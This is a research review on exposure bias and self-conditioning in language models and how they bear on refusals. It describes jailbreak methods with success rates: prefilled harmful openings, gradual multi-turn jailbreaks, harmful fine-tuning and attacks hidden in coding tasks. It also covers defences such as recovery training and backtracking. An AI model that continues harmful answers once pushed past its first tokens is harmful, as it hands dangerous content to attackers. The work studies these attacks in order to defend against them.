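*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes what goes wrong when a model learns from an expert who knew more than the transcript shows. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so it correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

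Then the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. But its choice appears in its history just as an expert's would, so it predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box. It will be wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model learned from the expert's actions that actions reveal hidden facts, but its own random choices don't reveal them.

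Bayes' rule shows where the mistake enters. Write θ for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The first is right when an expert who knew θ chose the action, and the second is right when the model chose it without knowing θ, as "do" indicates. The second leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$ because an action chosen without knowing θ is not evidence about θ. The model can still learn about θ from the consequences of its action.

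Ortega and colleagues also simulated this delusion with a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. Under the correct rule, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. Under the first rule, it rises to 33%, twice the figure for any other arm, because the model treats its own random choice as the expert's. In the simulation, models that used the first rule tended to repeat their early choices and often settled on the wrong arm.

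*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language. A model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper fills in "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess is now part of the text, and people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

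They add that the hidden fact can be the speaker's identity. A model trained on text from many agents learns to infer from someone's actions what kind of agent is acting and what that agent will do next. This version applies most directly to safety training. Suppose that careful assistants wrote 90% of the training conversations and lax ones wrote 10%, and that careful assistants make a concession 2% of the time and lax ones 50%. After a concession, the probability that the assistant is lax rises from 10% to about 74%. If the model itself makes a concession by an unlucky draw, the same inference makes a lax continuation more likely. This would produce the jump in risk that the ten-turn example assumed.

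More of the same data would not help, because an early slip in those transcripts does predict a later one. This is the main difference from ordinary compounding error, which shrinks as the model gets better at copying the expert. Different data could help, such as conversations in which an assistant makes a concession and then refuses to go further. Those examples weaken the link between an early slip and a later one, regardless of who wrote the early slip.

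Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested how often the delusion persists. Their learner repeatedly chose among five arms and received noisy feedback on each choice. In some settings, a learner that treated its past actions as the expert's kept pulling the arm it chose first through 2,000 steps of feedback, and so was right only one time in five. In others it eventually did as well as the expert, and a small change in the noise could determine which outcome occurred. A learner that treated its actions as its own matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. These learners applied Bayes' rule exactly, so the experiment demonstrates the logic of the argument but does not measure how strongly a trained chat model shows the effect.

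The effect is probably weaker in chat models. Ortega and colleagues note that the two updates nearly agree when the observations reveal the hidden fact, and an openly dangerous request leaves little to infer about the user's purpose, whatever the assistant said earlier. The argument also concerns imitation, whereas reinforcement learning on fixed histories rewards a reply on its own merits. It can therefore teach a model to refuse after a concession, provided the histories include concessions. The effect should be strongest when the user's purpose is unclear, as it is by design in a gradual jailbreak, and the training data contain few examples of an assistant changing course.

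Ortega and colleagues propose removing the delusion by letting the model act and then having an expert who knows the hidden fact show the right action, much as in DAgger. They explain that recordings alone cannot replace this expert without further assumptions, because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the delusion, and they found that it reduced the delusion in small models playing simple games.

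### Why refusals are a special case

Most of this theory adds up errors over time, which suits text quality because each clumsy sentence makes a story slightly worse. With dangerous information, the first full answer may do all the damage. If so, the number of harmful turns that follow hardly matters, and the three cases in the table are equally bad. The theory then predicts slower than quadratic growth, because the chance that the model ever departs from the expert is at most *Te*. Compounding still matters, but only before the first serious failure, when small concessions make that failure more likely.

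An attacker can also start again after a failed attempt and needs to succeed only once, so an average failure rate that would be tolerable for minor errors gives little protection. If attempts are independent, a 9.6% chance of failure per conversation becomes 63% over ten conversations. With concessions, the 22% chance becomes 92%.

The attacker's influence on the history is a deeper problem for the theory. Gao and colleagues draw the user's next message from fixed probabilities, and the *T²e* argument likewise depends on users responding as they did in the recordings. An average error rate is informative under that assumption, but an average of 1% could mean a 1% risk in every history or certain failure in one history out of a hundred. An ordinary user faces the same average risk in both cases. In the second, an attacker who learns how to bring about the bad histories will succeed every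 time, even though the model hasn't changed.

Live training has the same weakness if the users in training are unlike the attackers the model later meets. The guarantee Gao and colleagues prove for their method weakens as the histories that matter become rarer in training, and attackers have good reason to look for rare ones. Wang and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for static histories and for errors in a user simulator.

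Safety is in one respect easier to recover than text quality, because a model can nearly always decline when a conversation is heading towards a harmful answer, whereas a novel that has contradicted itself may have no good next sentence. In the ten-turn example, if the risk stays at 10% for the turn after a concession and the model then returns to its usual caution half the time, the chance of a harmful reply falls from about 22% to about 15%, even though the model makes concessions as readily as before.

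## How much does exposure bias matter in practice?

In theory, errors could do anything from not accumulating at all to growing with the square of a text's length. Several groups have measured where real language models fall in that range, and the two best-known measurements seem to contradict each other. Nearly all of this work concerns prose, translation or arithmetic, so it applies to refusals only by analogy.

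### Replacing the model's words with real text

If a model's own earlier words make it write worse, it should write better after real text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the final version of their 2019 preprint, tested this on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on Wikipedia articles. Each trial started with the first 20 words of an article. The next 20 to 100 words, called the prefix, came either from the same article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the researchers scored only those. Their measure is a ratio:

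$$\text{EB}(l)=\frac{f(P_{M|D(l)},\,P_D)}{f(P_{M|M(l)},\,P_D)}$$

Here $P_{M|D(l)}$ stands for the model's continuations after *l* words of real text, $P_{M|M(l)}$ for its continuations after *l* words of its own, and $P_D$ for real articles. The score *f* is higher for better or more varied text. A ratio of 1 means the model scores the same after its own words as after real text, and 1.10 means it scores 10% higher after real text. If errors accumulated, the ratio would rise with *l*.

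The ratio hardly changed with length. On three measures of quality, which compare short word sequences with those in real articles, it stayed between 0.998 and 1.004 at every length. On one measure of variety, it rose from 1.002 after 20 words to 1.010 after 100, which is the clearest sign of growth in the results but still very small.

These scores are coarse, because a sentence can share many word sequences with Wikipedia and still contradict the paragraph before it. He and colleagues also asked people to rate the continuations from 0 to 5. With 60-word prefixes, quality averaged 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. The raters saw a larger difference in how well the continuation fitted what came before, but it was only about 3% and did not grow with length. Part of that difference probably arises because flaws in the model's prefixes make them harder to continue sensibly.

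The test can detect damage. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real prefix, the ratio rose to 1.06 for 20 words and 1.11 for 100. But much of the loss disappeared if the model wrote for a while before scoring began. The researchers call this self-recovery and suspect that it offsets the harm from exposure bias.

The preprint also argues that the harm should be small because a model that often writes a particular opening has probably seen it many times in training, and so has had plenty of practice at continuing it. To show what a larger harm would require, He and colleagues used a language with only the words A and B, in which every two-word sentence is equally common. They built a model by hand that starts 90% of its sentences with A, and continues badly after A and perfectly after B. By a measure based on next-word probabilities, its error was 1.8 times as large on its own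 prefixes as on real ones, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model. The argument assumes that the model generates all of the text itself, whereas in a conversation the user's messages also affect what the model has to continue.

The preprint suggested that exposure bias "could be an overestimated problem", but the final version omits this suggestion from its abstract and conclusion. The final version also warns that the results may not hold for other tasks. A good ratio does not imply good writing, since a model that ignored its history would score a perfect 1.

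### Measuring the distance from an oracle

Arora and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives each possible next token with those of an "oracle" standing in for the ideal writer. The model was the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the oracle was a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. The error at each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the oracle's probability to the model's, averaged over the tokens the oracle might choose.

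They measured this error both on real text and on text that GPT-2 had written. Let $g_l$ be the average error per token on real text and $G_l$ the total error over *l* tokens of the model's own text. If errors did not accumulate, $G_l$ would be $l\,g_l$. The excess error is the percentage above that baseline:

$$\text{excess}(l)=100\times\frac{G_l-l\,g_l}{l\,g_l}$$

GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages, in sequences of up to 512 tokens. The total error grew almost quadratically, and the excess depended heavily on the decoding method, the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities:

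| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always take the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search: keep the five most probable partial texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling after flattening the probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
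| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |

Human text scored 0.03 on the same repetition measure. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 often got stuck repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness breaks such loops before the history drifts too far from the model's training data.

The term "near-quadratic" makes these results sound worse than they are. If the excess grows in proportion to length, as *cl*, the total error is $l\,g_l(1+cl)$, which contains a squared term however small *c* is. An excess of 70% after about 500 tokens corresponds to a *c* of about 0.0014, compared with about 1 in the theoretical worst case. The total error was therefore 1.7 times the baseline, compared with about 500 times in the worst case.

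A second finding matters more for testing. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts recorded text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with GPT-2's average error on real text but only 0.40 with its average error on text it generated itself. A developer who tested GPT-2 only on recorded text would have had a poor idea of how it behaved when generating its own.

### Why the two results differ

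The studies used different decoding methods and lengths. The study by He and colleagues mainly sampled from the model's own probabilities, with prefixes of at most 100 words. With the same decoding method, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39%, but over a much longer text. If the excess grows roughly in proportion to length, it would be about 8% after 100 tokens.

The two studies also measured different kinds of harm. A model's probabilities can move away from an oracle's while its next 20 words still read like Wikipedia text. He and colleagues also measured next-word probabilities, treating a large model as the true source of text and training a smaller one on its output. The smaller model's error was at most about 3% larger after its own prefixes than after the large model's. But their distance measures have a fixed maximum. Arora and colleagues' measure has no maximum because it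 uses a logarithm, so a few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate the total.

The choice of oracle is another reason to doubt the larger figure. GPT-2 was not trained on the Wikipedia collection used to make the oracle, so part of the gap comes from comparing a general model with a specialized one, not from whether a person or the model wrote the preceding text. The oracle may also be unreliable on strange text, such as the loops that greedy decoding produces, because it, like GPT-2, was trained on little of it.

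Both results can therefore be right. A small model's own text did little damage to the general quality of its next sentence, but over several hundred tokens its predictions drifted away from a good writer's, and with some decoding methods the text obviously failed. Arora and colleagues object that He and colleagues defined exposure bias informally. Arora and colleagues' definition is more precise, but it doesn't establish how much a reader would notice.

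### Translation outside the training domain

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the harm from exposure bias depends on how familiar the material is. They trained a German-to-English model on medical texts, then tested it on medical texts and on law, computing, film subtitles and the Koran. They counted hallucinations, meaning translations that read at least fairly fluently but have nothing to do with the source. For example, the model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations in the medical test and 33–35% in the others.

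To see why, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation and to a random sentence from the medical data. On unfamiliar material, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so once the model had started on an unrelated medical sentence, the German text did little to return it to the correct translation. On medical texts, the correct translation had a much larger advantage in the first few tokens, so the model seldom started on an unrelated sentence.

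Wang and Sennrich then continued training with a method that scores whole translations sampled from the model, so it learns from its own output. Hallucinations on unfamiliar material fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. Scores on medical texts barely changed. Most of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias was at most part of the cause. The method also rewards the quality of the whole sentence, which could explain some of the gain independently of exposure bias.

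A test on familiar material would have found almost no benefit. If the same holds for refusals, a model's safety could look the same on recorded and self-generated histories in ordinary conversations and differ only in unusual ones.

This fits the argument in *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) that exposure bias is a failure to generalise. A sufficiently flexible model can match its training text perfectly under teacher forcing, so problems arise only with histories the text did not cover. On this view, mixing the model's own words into training helps mainly because the model learns to handle unfamiliar histories better, and other ways of broadening the data might work as well. Schmidt supports this mostly by reasoning. Arora and colleagues object that neither Schmidt nor Wang and Sennrich tie the failure to generalise directly to exposure bias.

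### The same swap in recent chat models

All these models are tiny by current standards, and none had any chat training. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested models closer to today's systems. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the controller during a real flight over San Francisco Bay. The pilot's 36 messages were the same in every run. The history contained the model's own replies in half the runs and the real controller's replies in the other half.

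With a short prompt and a transcript of another flight as an example, the replies scored 0.244 for similarity to the real controller's, whether the model was given its own history or the real one. The prefix-swap ratio was therefore 1.00, as in the small Wikipedia model. With a long prompt full of rules and restrictions, the score was 0.159 with the model's own history and 0.224 with the real one, a ratio of 1.41. All nine models did better with the real history under this prompt. The restrictions made the models less likely to commit themselves, so they sometimes answered just "Roger". After one such answer, another was more likely, and in one run the model missed a required handover to another controller that it got right when given the real history.

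The ratio of 1.41 may be somewhat inflated. He et al. warn that in dialogue, real earlier text can give away part of the reference answer, and here the real history gave every model some of the controller's vocabulary. It also caused a new kind of error, in which the models copied the real controller's habit of reporting wind and air pressure but invented the values.

### Errors that breed errors

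The "Roger" loop is an example of self-conditioning, in which errors in the history make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) named the effect and tested it directly. Chat models received a list of common words, each with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with the result. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but even the best in the first round of tests, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

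The length of the history alone might cause this decline. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong.

Even with an entirely correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell in the large models too as the share of injected errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the history sets, including a pattern of mistakes. This is the same ability that lets them learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

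Thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the software removed the reasoning from previous turns before each new turn. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped models without thinking, but asking those models to reason step by step or check their work did not fix the problem. Reinforcement learning may also matter by itself, by rewarding correct results rather than likely continuations.

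Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors into the history themselves, so they measured the effect of wrong content rather than the effect of the model having written it. Self-conditioning could therefore also occur in a static transcript that contains another assistant's mistakes, so it is related to exposure bias but not identical to it.

### Longer histories and wrong histories

Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) separated the causes further, using a simple bookkeeping task of up to 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode had to number the record, add two figures and identify whether the record's code had appeared before. The model's own answers stayed in its history. Without intervention, the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps.

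A block of irrelevant text before each message made the numbering fail in all 20 runs, although nobody had put an error in the history. In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and all 20 runs carried the wrong count forward. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

Extra text and wrong content can therefore each cause failure without the other. Serval could not establish whether the irrelevant text did the damage through its length or by breaking up the layout. In the wrong-count case, the model still added 1 correctly at every step, as the task required, so it carried one error forward without making new ones. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rate of new errors rose. A safety test should also distinguish between a model that refers back to a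 harmful sentence it has already written and one that has become more likely to write new ones.

Agents show related behavior. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Neither a more informative error message nor an instruction not to repeat the call measurably changed the probability of repetition. But quoting the failed call in the error message, so that it appeared twice in the history, roughly doubled that probability. The text of the call in the history seemed to influence the models more than the information that it had failed.

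Text the model did not write can also cause errors. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), users stated a value and later changed it, and the models sometimes kept using the old one. Hiding the old value from the model improved the outcome in 13 of 29 such failures for a Qwen model and 34 of 121 for a Llama model. So seeing the old value caused some of the failures, but apparently not most.

### Do models recover?

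Agents often recover from their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that made more than one error in the same task. Across 613 pairs of errors, the agents recovered from 56.8% of the later ones without help, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, possibly because the agent could reuse its earlier fix. Laban and colleagues (2025) found, in Serval's summary, that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover, so this is too pessimistic as a general rule.

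Agents that recovered from every error also completed more tasks. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovery may not explain the whole difference, because easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely. Agents also have an advantage over chat models because a failed command usually produces an error message, whereas a user who wants a harmful answer is unlikely to point out that the assistant should not have given it.

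### What this predicts for refusals

These results suggest that a model's own history should do little to weaken its refusals in ordinary conversations. Larger effects should appear under unusual conditions, like the unfamiliar texts in translation or the restrictive prompt in air traffic control.

If self-conditioning carries over to safety, a model that concedes once should be more likely to concede again, and one that refuses should be more likely to refuse again. A self-generated history could therefore protect a model as well as weaken it. There is some evidence that judgements behave this way. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers influence its later judgements on different questions, even when it isn't asked to be consistent. In each model, removing a single direction from the network's internal activity left at most 17% of this influence. The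 strength and form of the effect depended on the model's size and training, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

But a lapse in refusal differs from a wrong sum, and some of the differences favour safety. In a running total, each answer depends on the last, so a model that makes a mistake must either recalculate from the beginning or carry the mistake forward. A model doesn't need a correct earlier answer to refuse an openly dangerous request.

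In a gradual jailbreak, however, the latest message may look harmless unless the model also considers the earlier turns. The thinking models that avoided self-conditioning did not refer to their earlier answers, which works for sums because the words to add up are all in the user's messages. A model that judged each request in isolation might avoid being swayed by its own concessions but fail to notice where the conversation was heading.

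The correct sum also doesn't depend on what the assistant has already said, while the right response to a sensitive question can depend on context. A detailed medical answer may be fine for a nurse, and if the assistant's earlier replies assumed the user was a nurse, that is some evidence that more detail is acceptable. Training can't simply teach the model to ignore such evidence, but an attacker can create it on purpose.

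None of these experiments included an attacker who adapts to the model's answers. The words in Sinha and colleagues' task and the messages in the pilot were the same whatever the model said. An attacker's messages depend on the model's answers, so lapses in refusal could multiply faster than arithmetic errors. On the other hand, some safety training includes conversations in which the assistant has already misbehaved, while models probably get much less practice at adding correctly after a long run of wrong totals.

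## Can a model still refuse after it has begun a harmful answer?

The shortest self-generated history is the beginning of a single reply. Once a model has written "Sure" in response to a dangerous request, that word influences every word after it. Refusal examples nearly always refuse in the opening words, so a model trained on them sees hardly any harmful answers that start and then stop.

Finished models also rarely refuse if they don't do so at once. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. It refused 480 of them, and all but two of those refusals came within the first five tokens.

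### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changes a model at each point in an answer. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They then compared two versions of the same model as it read these answers, the base model from before chat training and the safety-trained one. At token *k* the difference is

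$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is the request and $h_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token *k*. The KL divergence is 0 when every possible next token has the same probability under both versions, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the safety-trained model's predictions of a harmful answer differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens, but much less after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

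Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it wrote the whole reply itself. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the figure rose to 57.0%. The base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2% to 16% when its reply had to start with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", because pretraining had already taught it how a refusal continues.

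However, forcing every reply to open with a refusal is a poor defence. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tested this as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B. The model handled 99.0% of one set of harmful requests safely, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 10% to 29% on one test and from 11% to 24% on another.

Ordinary training can leave later tokens unprotected because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In an extreme case described by Qi and colleagues, training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leaves the probability of each later token at 1. The full harmful answer then has probability 0, so sampling complete replies doesn't reveal the problem, even though the model will finish the answer if someone gets it past the first token.

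Imitation doesn't teach a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, since people writing example refusals have no reason to start with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies has almost nothing to penalise, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening. On-policy data, like static transcripts, can therefore lack examples of replies that begin harmfully.

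Further training can also undo protection concentrated in so few tokens. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the start of the reply. When the training method kept the model's token probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens, training on harmful examples raised the rate to only 4.6%.

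Qi and colleagues first released these results in June 2024, and the models they tested are now old. Some developers have since moved away from fixed refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which rewards a model for staying safe and helpful throughout its output rather than for a yes-or-no decision to refuse. A measure built around refusal openings may fit such models less well. But the pattern still appears under standard training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, direct preference optimisation scored 3.3 on average and a staged version of it scored 9.0. The staged version also resisted prefilled openings better.

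### Recovery examples

If the missing histories are the problem, the obvious remedy is to add them. Qi and colleagues built recovery examples, each of which joins a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. They trained the model to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

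The first term raises the probability of the refusal but not of the harmful words before it. *k* is 0 in half the examples, which gives an ordinary refusal, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The second term preserves the model's original answers *y′* to harmless requests *x′*. The weight α is 0.2.

Safety training with only 256 harmful requests cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's failure rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of the reply were prefilled, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were. It also helped against attacks that insert nothing into the reply. The failure rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% when the attacker varied the token-sampling settings. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

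The best evidence on needless refusals comes from *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which applied the same method to Llama-3-8B. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate went from 40.9% to 39.6%. The high starting rate suggests that this figure also counts the unsafe questions XSTest includes for contrast, so it could hide some change in needless refusals, but there is no sign of a large increase.

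### Refusing at every position

A recovery example contains one switch from harm to refusal. Yuan and colleagues suspected that this was too little practice, and added a second objective in what they call decoupled refusal training. In the same notation, the loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r\mid x,h_{<k})\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log P(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t})\Big]$$

Training makes "sorry" a more likely next word at every token of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives the model 200 chances to learn to switch to a refusal. The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests, with refusals from GPT-3.5 and harmful answers from a Llama model they had deliberately trained to comply.

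Training with both objectives cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8% on Llama-3-70B and from 79.1% to 8.7% on Mistral's 8×7B model. Most of the reduction came from the second, every-token objective. One attack hides its request in a coding task, and the harm becomes apparent only as the model fills in the code. This attack succeeded 86% of the time after ordinary safety training, 88% after training with harmful openings alone, and 21.5% after the every-token objective was added.

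However, needless refusals on XSTest rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. One likely reason is that harmful and harmless answers often begin similarly, so the model learns to apologise after innocent text. Zhao and colleagues suspect that randomly cut openings caused needless refusals in their own method for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues added 200 borderline XSTest examples to the training data, which reduced needless refusals on the remaining questions to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. Because the training and test questions were of the same kind, the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

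### Taking words back

A refusal in the middle of an answer leaves the harmful beginning on the user's screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a reset token. When the model produces it, the software hides the answer so far and shows the user only the new one. The hidden text stays in the model's history, where it may help the model identify the mistake.

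For each request, Zhang and colleagues had a good answer $y^+$ and an unsafe one $y^-$, which they cut off once a safety classifier flagged it. Supervised fine-tuning minimised

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\rho\,y^+\mid x,\text{prefix}(y^-))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

The next stage of training was direct preference optimisation. Some preference pairs favoured an answer that started badly and then reset over one that started badly and carried on, and others favoured an uninterrupted safe answer over one that reset and became unsafe.

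Fine-tuning alone barely helped, because the models almost never used the reset. Llama-3-8B used it on 0.2% of the safety tests after fine-tuning and on 49.9% after preference training. After preference training, its rate of unsafe answers was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for the same training without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. The difference for Llama was far larger when the opening of the answer was prefilled, with rates of 2.6% with resets and 85.0% without.

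Many of these resets were false alarms, since the model reset about half the time on requests that the ordinary version mostly answered safely. On the safety tests, the first useful word came about a second later. The models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety, so ordinary users would notice little. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often a false alarm turned a helpful answer into a refusal.

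Resetting also wastes a long answer that contains one bad passage. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trained models to mark and replace only the harmful part. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, simplified the command to "delete the last *X* tokens" and taught it in two stages. They first inserted harmful passages into safe answers written by the model being trained, and trained it to remove them. In the second stage the model wrote its own answers, and training maximised

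$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

A second model judged each complete output. The reward was 1 for a safe answer or a successful correction, −1 for harmful text left in place, −0.5 for deleting something harmless, and −0.2 for a correction that failed. A smaller imitation term kept the inserted errors in the training mix.

The ranges below are attack success rates across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

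| Training | Harm inserted partway | Ordinary harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat training | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Backtracking learned from inserted errors | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Inserted errors, then reinforcement learning with backtracking | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Training on inserted errors was enough for tests that inserted harmful text, and adding practice on the model's own output did not improve those results. That practice helped a lot on ordinary requests, where any harmful text came from the model itself. When Sel and colleagues blocked backtracking in one finished model, its failure rate on ordinary requests rose from 1% to 18%, so the model was still starting harmful answers and then deleting them. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. The reward discouraged needless deletions, but the published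 comparisons do not include rates of needless refusal.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models think before they answer, so each reply contains more earlier text that can influence the answer and more places to go wrong. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several such models the first 200 words of reasoning from a weaker, less safe model. The share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 35%. Giving weaker models safer reasoning made their answers safer, so the models seemed to follow whatever direction the text had taken.

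Their remedy, RECAP, places flawed reasoning *c* in the history during reinforcement learning and rewards only the final answer. Simplified, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[R(x,y_{\text{answer}})\big]$$

The model is trained only on the tokens after the inserted reasoning. This reasoning favours complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless requests, so the model has to overcome both kinds of mistake to earn a high reward. About half the safety prompts have no inserted reasoning.

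Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers 55% of the time after flawed reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the inserted reasoning, reduced that to 20.8%, and RECAP reduced it to 1.3%. Helpfulness on XSTest fell from 90.4% to 78.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning but was 91.9% with RECAP. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also became much safer, with no loss on XSTest under either method. Unlike decoupled refusal training, RECAP trains the model to abandon mistaken refusals, which probably explains why it avoided the same loss of helpfulness.

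The model did worse when every harmful request came with flawed reasoning than when only some did, apparently because it got no practice at starting to reason safely by itself. Inserting safe reasoning was worse than inserting nothing, since the model could earn its reward just by following that reasoning.

### Is this exposure bias?

The remedies support part of the exposure-bias account. Models failed in histories that were missing from their training, and adding a modest number of those histories greatly reduced the failures. But the remedies worked even though most of the added openings were off-policy, taken from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, deliberately corrupted models or old datasets.

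Peng and colleagues tested the effect of authorship more directly by training a Qwen model with flawed reasoning from either a related model or a small Llama model. On harmful requests with flawed reasoning inserted, the trained model gave safe answers 99.7% of the time in both cases. The ordinary reinforcement learning they used for comparison was already on-policy, yet it left many failures that training with another model's flawed reasoning could fix. For this kind of failure, including a flawed beginning in training seems to matter much more than which model wrote it.

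Sel and colleagues' results on ordinary requests are the best evidence that the model's own errors matter too. But the second stage also added a new reward and 550 hours of processor time, compared with 250 for the first, and these may have contributed to the results. Sel and colleagues did not run a fair test, which would put the same effort into training on errors written by another model.

An attacker may prefill an opening that the model would almost never write itself. But rare harmful openings also matter when nobody edits the reply, because random sampling can produce them if a user asks repeatedly. When Zhang and colleagues drew ten replies to each request, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the requests, and the backtracking version to 16%.

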